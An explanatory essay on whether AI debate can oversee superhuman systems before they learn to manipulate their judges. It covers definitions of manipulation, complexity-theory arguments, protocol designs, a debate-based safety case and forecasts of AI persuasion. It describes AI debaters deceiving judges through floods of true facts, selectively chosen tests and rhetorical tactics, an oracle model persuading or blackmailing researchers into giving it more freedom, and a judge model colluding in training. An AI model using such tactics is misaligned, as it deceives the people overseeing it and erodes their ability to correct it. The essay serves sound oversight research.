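# Can AI systems be overseen by argument before they learn to manipulate their judges?

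## What the question asks, and how persuasion differs from manipulation

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when their supervisors cannot fully check the work. The difficulty comes from how developers train language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers and mark the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. This teaches the model what the developers want only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

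*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how well a person can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks for a system to copy. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognize when they have been done. Some questions are harder still, because the answers may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to spot. A second system could point out flaws, but it may be mistaken, and then somebody has to point that out too. Asking the first system to justify its answer does not solve the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that people will often be unable to judge whether a superhuman system's justification is valid.

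A supervisor who cannot tell which answer is better still has to reward one, and rewards whichever is more convincing. This can happen without any intent to mislead. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that a system that learns from human answers may have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes the problem as a gap between the supervisor's immediate, superficial wishes, which training uses, and the wishes they would have on fuller reflection.

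One proposed remedy is to have AI systems argue in front of the supervisor, who judges the arguments. It relies on the hypothesis that, as systems pass human ability, they will give useful arguments before they learn to sway a judge in ways that bypass reasoning.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and each earns its reward by winning. Debate is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The judge is the person who decides which answer to accept or, in many experiments, a weaker model used in that person's place.

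Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska debater replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali debater answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has now learned two things about passports and can choose better than they could have alone. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors support partly by an analogy with complexity theory. It also needs debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

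Without the Alaska debater, the set-up becomes consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge and is rewarded when the judge accepts its answer. The consultant recommends Bali, and the passport comes up only if the consultant mentions it or the judge thinks to ask. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline because comparing it with debate shows what the opponent adds. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael traces that use to an experiment for which the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue before human judges.

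### Reasons, deception and influence without reasons

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by whatever means. Some writers use the word more narrowly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both. The broad sense suits the study of oversight better, since a training process receives the same verdict however a debater obtained it.

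A debater can change the judge's mind by offering a true, relevant reason. The two-week passport service is such a reason if the service exists and the trip is more than two weeks away.

Deception also works through the judge's reasoning, but uses false or misleadingly selected claims. The Bali debater might say the wait is two weeks when it is currently five. Or it might say nothing false, but praise the beaches and cheap hotels and leave out that the rainy season has begun. The judge reasons well from what they were told and reaches the wrong answer.

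Non-rational influence works without giving the person a reason, for example through perception, emotion, habit or fatigue. A debater might flatter the judge's taste, or drag out the exchange until the judge agrees just to stop reading.

Manipulation is influence that works in a way the person would not endorse if they saw how it worked. It includes deception and much, but not all, non-rational influence. For example, few people would call it manipulative to dress up for a job interview, or to use a frightening picture to put someone off smoking, even if the picture tells them nothing new.

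These distinctions matter because the hypothesis covers only influence that bypasses reasoning. A debater can deceive a judge without any special insight into human psychology. It needs to know things about the subject that the judge doesn't, and it must already know such things for its arguments to be worth hearing. The knowledge that makes the Bali debater useful on passports also lets it mislead the judge about them. An opponent can expose the lie if it knows the truth and the judge recognizes that the opponent is right. If either condition fails, the judge will accept wrong answers while reasoning soundly, and oversight will have failed long before any system learns to manipulate the judge's perception or mood.

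An experiment from October 2026 gives some idea of how far tactics that fall between honest argument and outright trickery can sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue over detective stories with known culprits, then asked 369 people to read one debate each and name the culprit. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any. In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical tactic: exploiting first impressions, committing logical fallacies, piling on jargon, or padding its case. The tactics were used equally for the right and the wrong suspect, and verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

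The tactics differ in kind. A fallacy presents a bad argument as a good one, which is close to deception, while jargon lends authority without adding a reason. The experiment was too small to distinguish their effects. The four estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates, regenerating each one until its tactic swung at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. The 8.6-point figure is therefore for tactics that had already been mildly selected for effectiveness, which is a fair approximation of what training for a judge's approval would do.

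Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not settle everything, because debaters can still choose which truths to present and how to order and frame them.

### A borderline case: the flood of true facts

Suppose the debater arguing for Bali sends the judge sixty statements, all true and relevant to the choice. The judge has time to weigh perhaps ten, and picks Bali with a vague feeling that nobody could find so much to say for a bad destination. This is plausible, since models that pack more facts into their answers tend to persuade better. Philosophers and AI researchers have offered several accounts of manipulation, and they disagree about whether this case counts.

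*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. All sixty statements in the flood are in plain view, but the judge does not see that the quantity of statements was persuasive in itself. The paper does not count purely informational "nudges" such as nutrition labels as manipulation because they encourage people to slow down and reflect, whereas sixty statements against the clock do the opposite. However, a judge who paused to ask "why am I convinced?" might notice the effect of quantity fairly easily, so whether the flood is manipulation depends on how hard the influence must be to notice. The definition is also difficult to apply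 to AI because it requires an intention, and whether a trained system has intentions is disputed.

Another group of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. Robert Noggle reviews this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) and finds it too narrow or too broad, depending on what "bypassing" means. Read literally, the word fits subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, and very little else. It would exclude guilt trips and nagging, and also the flood, because the judge is reading and thinking throughout. If bypassing means any non-rational influence, dressing up for the interview counts as manipulation.

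Noggle also describes more promising versions that look at how an influence relates to reasons. Moti Gorin calls manipulation influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Michael Klenk calls it influencing someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. On Klenk's view, the flood is manipulative if the debater sends sixty facts because that wins, without regard for whether the judge can see what they show together. This description closely fits a system trained on approval, even if only a mind can "disregard" something in Klenk's sense. Training makes whatever won last time more likely, and the reward doesn't depend on whether it won by revealing a reason.

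El-Sayed and co-authors define persuasion and manipulation by the AI's output rather than the mind behind it. An output is rationally persuasive when it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative when it is likely to change them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The flood meets both definitions, because it consists of relevant facts and exploits the shortcut of taking many reasons for good reasons. El-Sayed and co-authors concede that the distinction "is hard to sustain in practice" and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. This is probably the most honest position for classifying real messages, but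 it doesn't settle whether the flood is persuasion or manipulation.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, has treated a message as manipulative when it would get someone to act for a reason they do not endorse. Most people who learned that they had chosen Bali because the list was long would not endorse that reason, so the flood of sixty facts is manipulative by this test. It would not be if the same facts had persuaded the judge one by one over a quiet weekend. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) contains a similar contrast between people who understand and endorse how their beliefs changed and people who feel "played".

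Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a similar test, which counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. The two tests give different results when Bali really is the better holiday. The flood of arguments then led the judge to the choice they would have endorsed anyway, so Tarsney's test would not count it as manipulative, while a test of how the judge was persuaded would. The outcome may be all that matters for a single decision. In training, however, rewarding a system for winning by volume strengthens the habit, which will work equally well for a wrong answer next time.

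That is a good reason to define manipulation by the route, as above. The endorsement test also counts open pressure such as nagging as manipulation, which the hidden-influence account struggles to do, and it doesn't count harmless emotional appeals. Its weakness is that it depends on what a person would say after seeing how the influence worked, which nobody can observe directly, and a judge who has been thoroughly persuaded may endorse almost anything. Experimenters mostly count how often judges accept answers known to be wrong instead.

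### The capability band and its two edges

With these terms the hypothesis can take an exact form. Fix a subject, a judge, a limit on message length and a way of training the debaters. Now let the debaters' ability rise. The lower edge, *L*, is the ability at which their arguments begin to help, so that the judge decides more accurately with them than without. The upper edge, *U*, is the ability at which manipulation begins to succeed, meaning that it wins acceptance for wrong answers more often than the supervisors can tolerate. The capability band is the range between the edges, and it exists if

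*L* < *U*.

The tolerable rate depends on the stakes. One bad verdict in fifty is a nuisance when choosing a holiday but could be a disaster when deciding whether a system is safe to release. Average accuracy can also mislead, because it may keep rising after the debaters have passed *U* if the successful manipulations affect only a few important questions.

Manipulation includes both deception and non-rational influence, and either can push it past the tolerable rate. If *D* is the ability at which deception alone would pass that rate, and *N* is the same point for non-rational influence, then *U* is at most the smaller of *D* and *N*. The original hypothesis, that useful arguments arrive before systems learn to bypass reasoning, means *L* < *N*. Safe oversight also needs *L* < *D*, and showing that nobody has yet found a way to hypnotize judges by text would not establish that.

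Both edges depend on the subject matter. In informal trials of a game in which debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, Irving's team found it extremely difficult to lie, because every claim led back to something the judge could check. They said they were less sure about moral questions and about cases where the judge already believes the false answer.

The judge's ability matters at least as much as the debaters'. Irving and Askell offer the intuition that debate may correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the biases of those below it. For a judge below the threshold, there might be no level of debater ability at which debate works.

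Irving and his co-authors doubted that a single short sentence could "mind hack" anyone. They recommended short statements so that an attack would need many of them, giving the opponent time to raise the alarm. Long exchanges let a system adjust to the listener and advance in steps too small to notice, which El-Sayed's group worries about in chatbots generally. But some true answers need a long explanation, so a tight length limit that raises *U* may also raise *L*.

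Another factor is optimization pressure, which is how hard training or search selects for outputs the judge will accept. After a million rounds of reward for winning arguments, a model may know the same facts as before, but it has had far more chances to find whatever wins. More pressure may lower *L*, by drawing out better arguments, but it may also lower *U*, and finding out which falls faster would take experiments.

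Ability is also not a single scale. Reaching the lower edge depends mostly on knowing the subject and explaining it well, while reaching the upper edge depends partly on a feel for people. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, treats persuasion as a loose family of abilities that includes one-to-one argument, mass campaigns, building relationships and deception, and argues that AI's skill at persuasion is much harder to measure than its skill at mathematics or cybersecurity. As of September 2026, Linch estimated that AI was somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader, although models had beaten professionals in conversations of 8 to 15 minutes. A system could thus be far better than its judge at mathematics and only middling at salesmanship, or the reverse. The inequality *L* < *U* makes sense only along the path developers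 actually take from one model to the next, and a different path could reverse the order.

There are broadly three answers to the question of order. The first is that the band exists, and people can use the systems inside it to help supervise later ones. The second is that manipulation comes first, because people are easier to steer than to inform, or because deception becomes possible as soon as a system knows more than its judge. The third is that optimization pressure matters more than capability, so a very able system might stay safe to listen to if its developers limited how hard it searches for a winning argument. They could, for instance, use a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted set of arguments instead of taking the single best one.

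## The case that oversight by argument works before manipulation does

Oversight by argument might work before manipulation does because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an opponent needs to find only one place where it breaks. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the game with the hidden photograph. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob has to maintain that the animal is a dog, so he says the green spot is a blade of grass. He now has a second lie to defend, and Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The dispute narrows to a single pixel, which Alice can reveal and Bob cannot fake.

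If refuting a lie is generally easier than telling one, developers can train for honesty without first defining it. They reward whichever debater wins, and the debaters learn that true claims are the ones that survive. Neither debater has to lie, because unlike opposing lawyers, both may give the same answer. A debater may also argue that the question is too hard to settle in the time available. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this when the argument holds up, and a debate that ends this way is unhelpful but harmless.

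In 2018 the evidence for overseeing AI by debate came only from a toy experiment. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing six of the image's pixels to a third program, the judge. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from random pixels, while the honest program won 88.9% of the debates. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to name its false digit in advance and could switch digits during the debate.

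### From one checked answer to a long debate

More formal support comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple program, *H*, that reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". *H* has to run in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the range of questions they can settle depends on how many moves they make.

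With no moves, the judge answers the question *q* alone by computing *H*(*q*). This covers the class P, the problems a fast program can solve.

With one move, Alice supplies some evidence *x* and the judge checks it. The answer is yes if there is any *x* that the judge accepts:

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. For example, a completed sudoku grid is easy to check even if the puzzle is very large and hard to solve. Ordinary training on human approval corresponds to NP, because a person has to be able to verify each answer.

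With two moves, Bob gets to reply with *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Alice now wins only if she has an *x* that stands up to every possible *y*. This lets the judge settle questions such as which option is best. A judge who can compare any two holiday destinations can find the best of thousands, because if Alice names any destination other than the best, Bob will name a better one and win.

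Each extra pair of moves adds another "there is" and another "for all" to the formula. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

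Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She then has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob challenges that half. Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her count for each half | True counts | Bob challenges |
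|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, sees that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. In the whole debate, the judge has done only four additions and one primality test. If Alice had said six, she could have given true counts at every stage, and Bob would have had nothing false to challenge. Each round halves the range, so a dispute over a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds and still ends with the judge testing one number.

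The full justification for an answer is the whole tree of possible arguments and replies, which is too large for anyone to read, so the judge sees only one branch. That branch is evidence about the rest of the tree only because both debaters chose their moves to win. If Bob had been too weak to notice which half was false, the judge would have learned nothing from the result.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since they do not expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE. A more important gap for the question of manipulation is that the theorem's judge is a fixed program that answers easy questions correctly however a debater presents them. Suppose *H* instead has a defect, so that some message *x* makes it output "true" no matter what Bob replies. The formula is then true simply because such an *x* exists, and a strong enough Alice will find it and win every debate,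 whether or not she is right. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect that able debaters can help a weak judge, which concerns the lower edge *L*. It gives no information about the upper edge *U*, because it assumes a judge whom nobody can manipulate.

### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem also relies on debaters who can compute anything. Bob knew which half to challenge each time because he could count the primes in it. A real debater may know that an argument contains an error but be unable to find it, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposed a way to avoid this for some kinds of problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method with stronger guarantees.

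Their rules require Alice to build arguments that don't depend on any single point. Suppose she says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the sound papers in the field, about two thirds, support it. Bob can check this by sampling papers instead of reading the whole literature. If most of the papers don't support the assumption, then at most half do, and Alice has misdescribed at least a sixth of them. A paper that Bob picks at random from her two thirds then has at least a 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4 chance of being misdescribed. If he checks ten, the chance that he finds no misdescribed papers is at most about 6%.

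If Alice had instead claimed 50 papers out of 99, one error would overturn her conclusion and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let Bob object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses if he can show that it is.

The measure of fragility is a number, ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. If Bob samples in the best way, his chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ, so ρ is 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers. If the debaters keep splitting sub-claims, for *d* levels in total, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he reaches one in at least 1 run in 64. Checking every branch would take about 970,000 checks if each claim were split into 99 sub-claims.

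Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. The earlier protocol guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy had some winning reply. That reply might depend on the dishonest strategy in complicated ways, which would make it hard to learn in training. The new guarantee also applies to each question, whereas the old one applied on average.

Some true conclusions depend on every step of a long argument, and the scheme cannot handle those. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can query human judgement but not look inside it. Their proof also takes the person's ruling on the final sub-claim as given. Like the 2018 theorem, it makes the judge's task smaller without showing that the judge will do it well.

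### Short statements and narrow questions

Giving judges less to read could protect them from manipulation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate a judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three bits of Alice's work, namely the step's output and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the pointer takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits. Their aim was to save people's time, but a judge who reads so little is also very hard to charm or wear down.

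Human judges in ordinary debates read sentences, which give debaters more room to manipulate them. Irving and colleagues accept that a strong enough system might talk a person into something dangerous through text alone, so they want debaters to keep their statements short. Suppose an attack needs 200 words of preparation before the judge stops thinking clearly. If no statement may exceed 20 words, the attacker needs ten turns, and its opponent has nine chances to expose the attempt before the last of them. The opponent has a strong incentive to do this, because it wins the debate. It also has the easier job, at least early on, while the judge can still think clearly.

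This argument holds only if the opponent recognizes the attack and the judge believes the warning. False alarms must also not win debates, or debaters will learn to accuse each other of manipulation whether or not it has happened. Irving and colleagues also note that, during training, two debaters might both learn to be honest and then forget how to catch lies because neither tells any. One could then go back to lying and win for a while, so a lack of recent attacks on the judge doesn't show that the system is safe.

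There is little evidence on whether judges heed such warnings. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories, rhetorical tactics moved verdicts even with an opponent present. But when the researchers added a tactic to one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point it out. The result therefore shows how people respond to a tactic that nobody challenges.

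Christiano takes the idea of limiting what the judge sees much further in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines a large group of people, or systems that imitate them, who answer a hard question by splitting it into pieces so that no one sees the whole. An attack is any series of messages that makes a member of the group stop cooperating. Let *k*_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and *k*₀ the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split any further. The scheme requires

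*k*₀ < *k*_A,

so that the group can always break a question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. The condition has the same shape as *L* < *U*, but it concerns the size of messages instead of the ability of debaters. Some questions have to be big enough to reason with and still too small to manipulate anyone.

Christiano measures the complexity of a question *Q* as −log μ(*Q*), where μ(*Q*) is the probability that a well-meaning person choosing questions at random would choose *Q*. He doubts that this is the right definition, but people could test it. Ten people who each wrote a question every thirty seconds during working hours would produce about 2 million a year, and deliberately looking for attacks might find them ten to a thousand times as often as choosing questions at random. Christiano therefore thinks it would be easy to test whether 100 million random questions include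 an attack. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and does not know where in between the attacks would start.

By these numbers, the judge would be safe only with very short questions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10⁸ two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ falls between the number of seven-word phrases and the number of eight-word phrases. Real questions are more predictable than random strings of words, so the safe range would include somewhat longer questions, but not a paragraph of argument.

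Researchers sometimes call a judge restricted in this way a low-bandwidth overseer. The restriction destroys some abilities. A good translator can turn a French sentence into English without being able to explain how, so the translation gets worse when the work is split into tiny steps and no one may see the whole sentence. After enough rounds of splitting, the group may no longer know French and can only suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and hopes that the group could learn to use outside experts safely. It is an open question whether many such "impoverished" overseers could together still solve arbitrarily hard problems. A group can also go wrong even when its members cooperate. One member might work out what the user wants and another might find the behaviour that best fits that description, with neither noticing that the description was slightly off.

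A milder restriction would show the judge only three statements at a time from a debate of a hundred. Irving and colleagues note that the complexity result still holds, but they suspect people would judge less well. Like a tight length limit, this restriction probably raises both edges of the band, so it helps only if it raises the upper edge more.

### How good the judge has to be

A debate judge sometimes needs surprisingly little knowledge of the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine an argument about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters, Alice and Bob, end up disputing a single inference. They agree that a certain object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the object itself is unique. The judge doesn't know what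 the terms mean but can see that the conclusion follows, and rules for Bob. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this example unsettling. A debater might slip in a statement that looks like logic but isn't, and the judge would depend on the opponent to notice.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes a threshold model of when that dependence is safe. If a judge holds a prejudice but will drop it when somebody points it out, one debater can gain by doing so, and the verdict will be better than the judge's first thought. If the judge instead enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed, the debater who confirms it most skilfully wins, and further training makes the debaters better at confirming it. Irving and Askell expect a threshold because debate moves the first judge towards the truth and the second away from it.

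Voting has a similar threshold that is easier to calculate. If 101 judges make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Irving and Askell list teams of judges among the possible remedies for weak individual judgement. But the judges' mistakes won't be independent if a debater has found a weakness most people share, because it will then win over most of the judges at once.

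They have serious doubts about the threshold model and say it "is only intuition". The region between clear success and clear failure could be very wide. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also don't know which side of the threshold people are on, since people can reason about almost anything but are prone to many biases.

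One of their own informal trials failed because of a misunderstanding rather than bias. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the next trial the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged the debate identified the honest side. Two trials prove little, but they suggest that where a judge falls relative to the threshold depends partly on the rules, which developers can change.

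Developers can also choose and train their judges. Irving and Askell compare this to forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, stayed ahead for years, and did better still in teams. There may be similarly skilled "superjudges" of debates. Finding them would be difficult because the tests need debaters who are very good at lying. A judge who sees through clumsy liars may still fail against skilled ones.

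Debate can also be designed to tolerate the judge's mistakes. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving supposes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may overrule the judge's answers on up to that fraction. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of mistakes of that size. A lie that depends on one of the judge's mistakes should fail, because Bob can overrule that answer.

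The difficulty is deciding what ε is a fraction of. Judges who get 1% of everyday questions wrong would make 10,000 mistakes in a million questions, and debaters who have trained against them might steer every debate towards those 10,000. Bob can also defeat an honest argument that depends on a handful of answers by using his small quota of vetoes on exactly those. The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving replied that more expert time could help in some cases. Otherwise, he said, developers would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He conceded that this "isn't amazing". The margin for human error would then depend on how high ε could go before useful work stalled, instead of on how often people err.

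### Why a limited band might be enough

Debate would be valuable even if it only kept somewhat superhuman systems honest for long enough that people could use them to find better ways of supervising their successors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving published in May 2025, sets out what that would require. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use.

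The system in the sketch is slightly superhuman and does AI research, including alignment research, inside an AI company. It answers technical questions that would each take a person 5 to 15 days, but none that call for value judgements. One copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. After perhaps twelve hours it sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy, the "oracle", discusses ideas with the developers and cannot run code. Much of this is no longer hypothetical. In October 2026, Li and colleagues described systems that already do autonomous software engineering and new mathematical research.

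The argument that the isolated copy is safe has four steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The developers keep training it on debates during use, which holds its error rate below a limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to unacceptable harm.

The second step depends on the human judges. Buhl's team expect random mistakes to average out during training, but not systematic ones, such as a tendency to fall for claims that play on a bias or an emotion. The judges' systematic error must therefore be limited. Since people cannot judge every debate, a model would imitate them for most, and any systematic error in its imitation must be limited too.

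Developers could test the human part with trial debates in a subject like mathematics, where they know the answers. But good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to questions that nobody can check, and people may have biases that no one thought to test for. It is also unclear how low the error would have to be. The imitation could fail if the model that stands in for the judges deliberately misrepresented them, perhaps by colluding with the system in training. Buhl's team think this is easier to rule out, because that model does not need to be superhuman and developers could show that it lacks the ability to scheme.

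A limited band becomes useful in the fourth step. Buhl's team assume that the system is as hostile as its training allows and that every remaining error does as much damage as it can, rather than trying to predict which errors will get through. Safety then depends on how many bad actions a successful sabotage would take. As an invented example, suppose the system takes 10,000 actions in one run with an error rate of at most 0.1%, which allows about ten bad actions. The run is safe if producing a convincing false paper takes fifty bad actions, but not if it takes five. To raise the number needed, the company would have a separate checking model debate the finished paper several times, and would use the paper only if it passed every time. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from building up across runs.

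So the scheme can tolerate some successful manipulation, which puts the upper edge higher than it would be if a single bad verdict could cause a disaster. Buhl's team say the argument breaks down in such high-stakes uses, which will probably include the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that earlier systems, under careful conditions, could do the alignment research that later ones will require.

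The plan looks weak on manipulation because its four steps cover only the isolated copy, not the oracle. The oracle talks to the developers all day, and persuasion is its only means of affecting the world. Buhl's team say that the oracle needs a separate argument, which would have to address the risk that it persuades or blackmails researchers into giving it more freedom, but they do not supply one.

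The other weakness is the subject matter. Buhl's team chose AI research partly because they expect people to be less biased about it than about moral or emotional questions. Yet in a comment on scalable oversight, Irving is particularly worried about automated safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Judges who badly want a scheme to work will be less critical of arguments that it does. He adds that such systematic bias can defeat the plan before the debate protocol matters, since even a judge who saw every branch of the argument would get the answer wrong. Buhl's team expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and do not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines.

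## The case that manipulation arrives first

Critics doubt that human judgement, the weakest part of the plan to oversee AI by argument, would stay reliable for long enough. AI systems might learn to manipulate judges before learning to make useful arguments. Debate might also fail while judges are still thinking clearly, because an honest debater cannot show where its opponent's argument goes wrong.

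### Forecasts that persuasion comes early

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to outdo people at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Fox News). His post gave no reasons. Two years later, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he said he worries less about deliberate takeover than about the whole world talking to one model that keeps learning from those conversations and "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it.

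AI systems might learn to persuade early partly because persuasion is easy to train. A developer can find out within minutes whether a conversation changed someone's mind, by asking them. Checking whether an explanation is correct takes an expert, and it can take years to find out whether a long-term plan was good.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a fuller argument with five premises:

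1. AI's influence over people is well within the human range today.
2. It can go well beyond the best human persuaders, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest and likeliest routes to an AI takeover.
4. Even without a takeover, persuasion at or above the best human level could be catastrophic. It could spread false beliefs, or entrench preferences that people would not have reached by better reflection.
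5. People should do much more to prevent and counteract this.

The first premise is empirical. Linch now ranks AI above professional persuaders but below the best humans in laboratory conversations, and still below professionals in the wider world. The second is a forecast that nobody can check yet. The third is a judgement about strategy, based on the idea that a system that cannot yet act in the world by itself could convince people to act for it (Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). The fourth is partly a value judgement, since it assumes that some ways of forming preferences are better than others. The fifth is a recommendation.

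The second premise matters most for debate. Linch counts a system as superhumanly persuasive if it is substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. The term does not refer to hypnosis, or to "cognitive exploits" that hijack a mind as malicious code hijacks a program. A system that persuasive might win over a judge without using any trick that an opponent could point to.

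An AI system might not need to mislead the judge about any fact. Linch counts choosing which true experiments to run as a form of persuasion, one that game theorists have studied. Suppose a judge thinks a design has a 30% chance of being sound and will approve anything that reaches 50%. The system wants approval, so it proposes a test that every sound design passes, along with three in seven of the unsound ones, and it reports those rates honestly. Out of 100 such designs, 30 sound ones and 30 unsound ones pass. When a design passes, the judge correctly puts its chance of being sound at 50% and approves it. The judge has approved 30 unsound designs without believing anything false or making a mistake in reasoning. An opponent could prevent this by proposing a stricter test, but only if it knows of one.

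There are also reasons to expect persuasion to come late. A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the ability to persuade has long affected how many children people have. Evolution has therefore optimized human minds much more for persuasion than for mathematics, so machines should overtake people in mathematics and programming first. Events so far fit this prediction. AI systems were doing new mathematical research by October 2026, while Linch still places their persuasion within the human range. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research, following a November 2026 report by the evaluator METR on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

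However, a system could pass the upper edge of the band without superhuman persuasion. Human swindlers already fool careful people, so professional skill could be enough if nothing else protected the judge.

Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasiveness in studies has not carried over to the real world. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Tadepalli argues that this is because study volunteers have agreed to pay attention to long, detailed messages, and most other people have not. This is reassuring about elections but not about debate, because a judge's job is to read to the end, which puts the judge in much the same position as the volunteers. The judge's main extra protection is the opposing debater.

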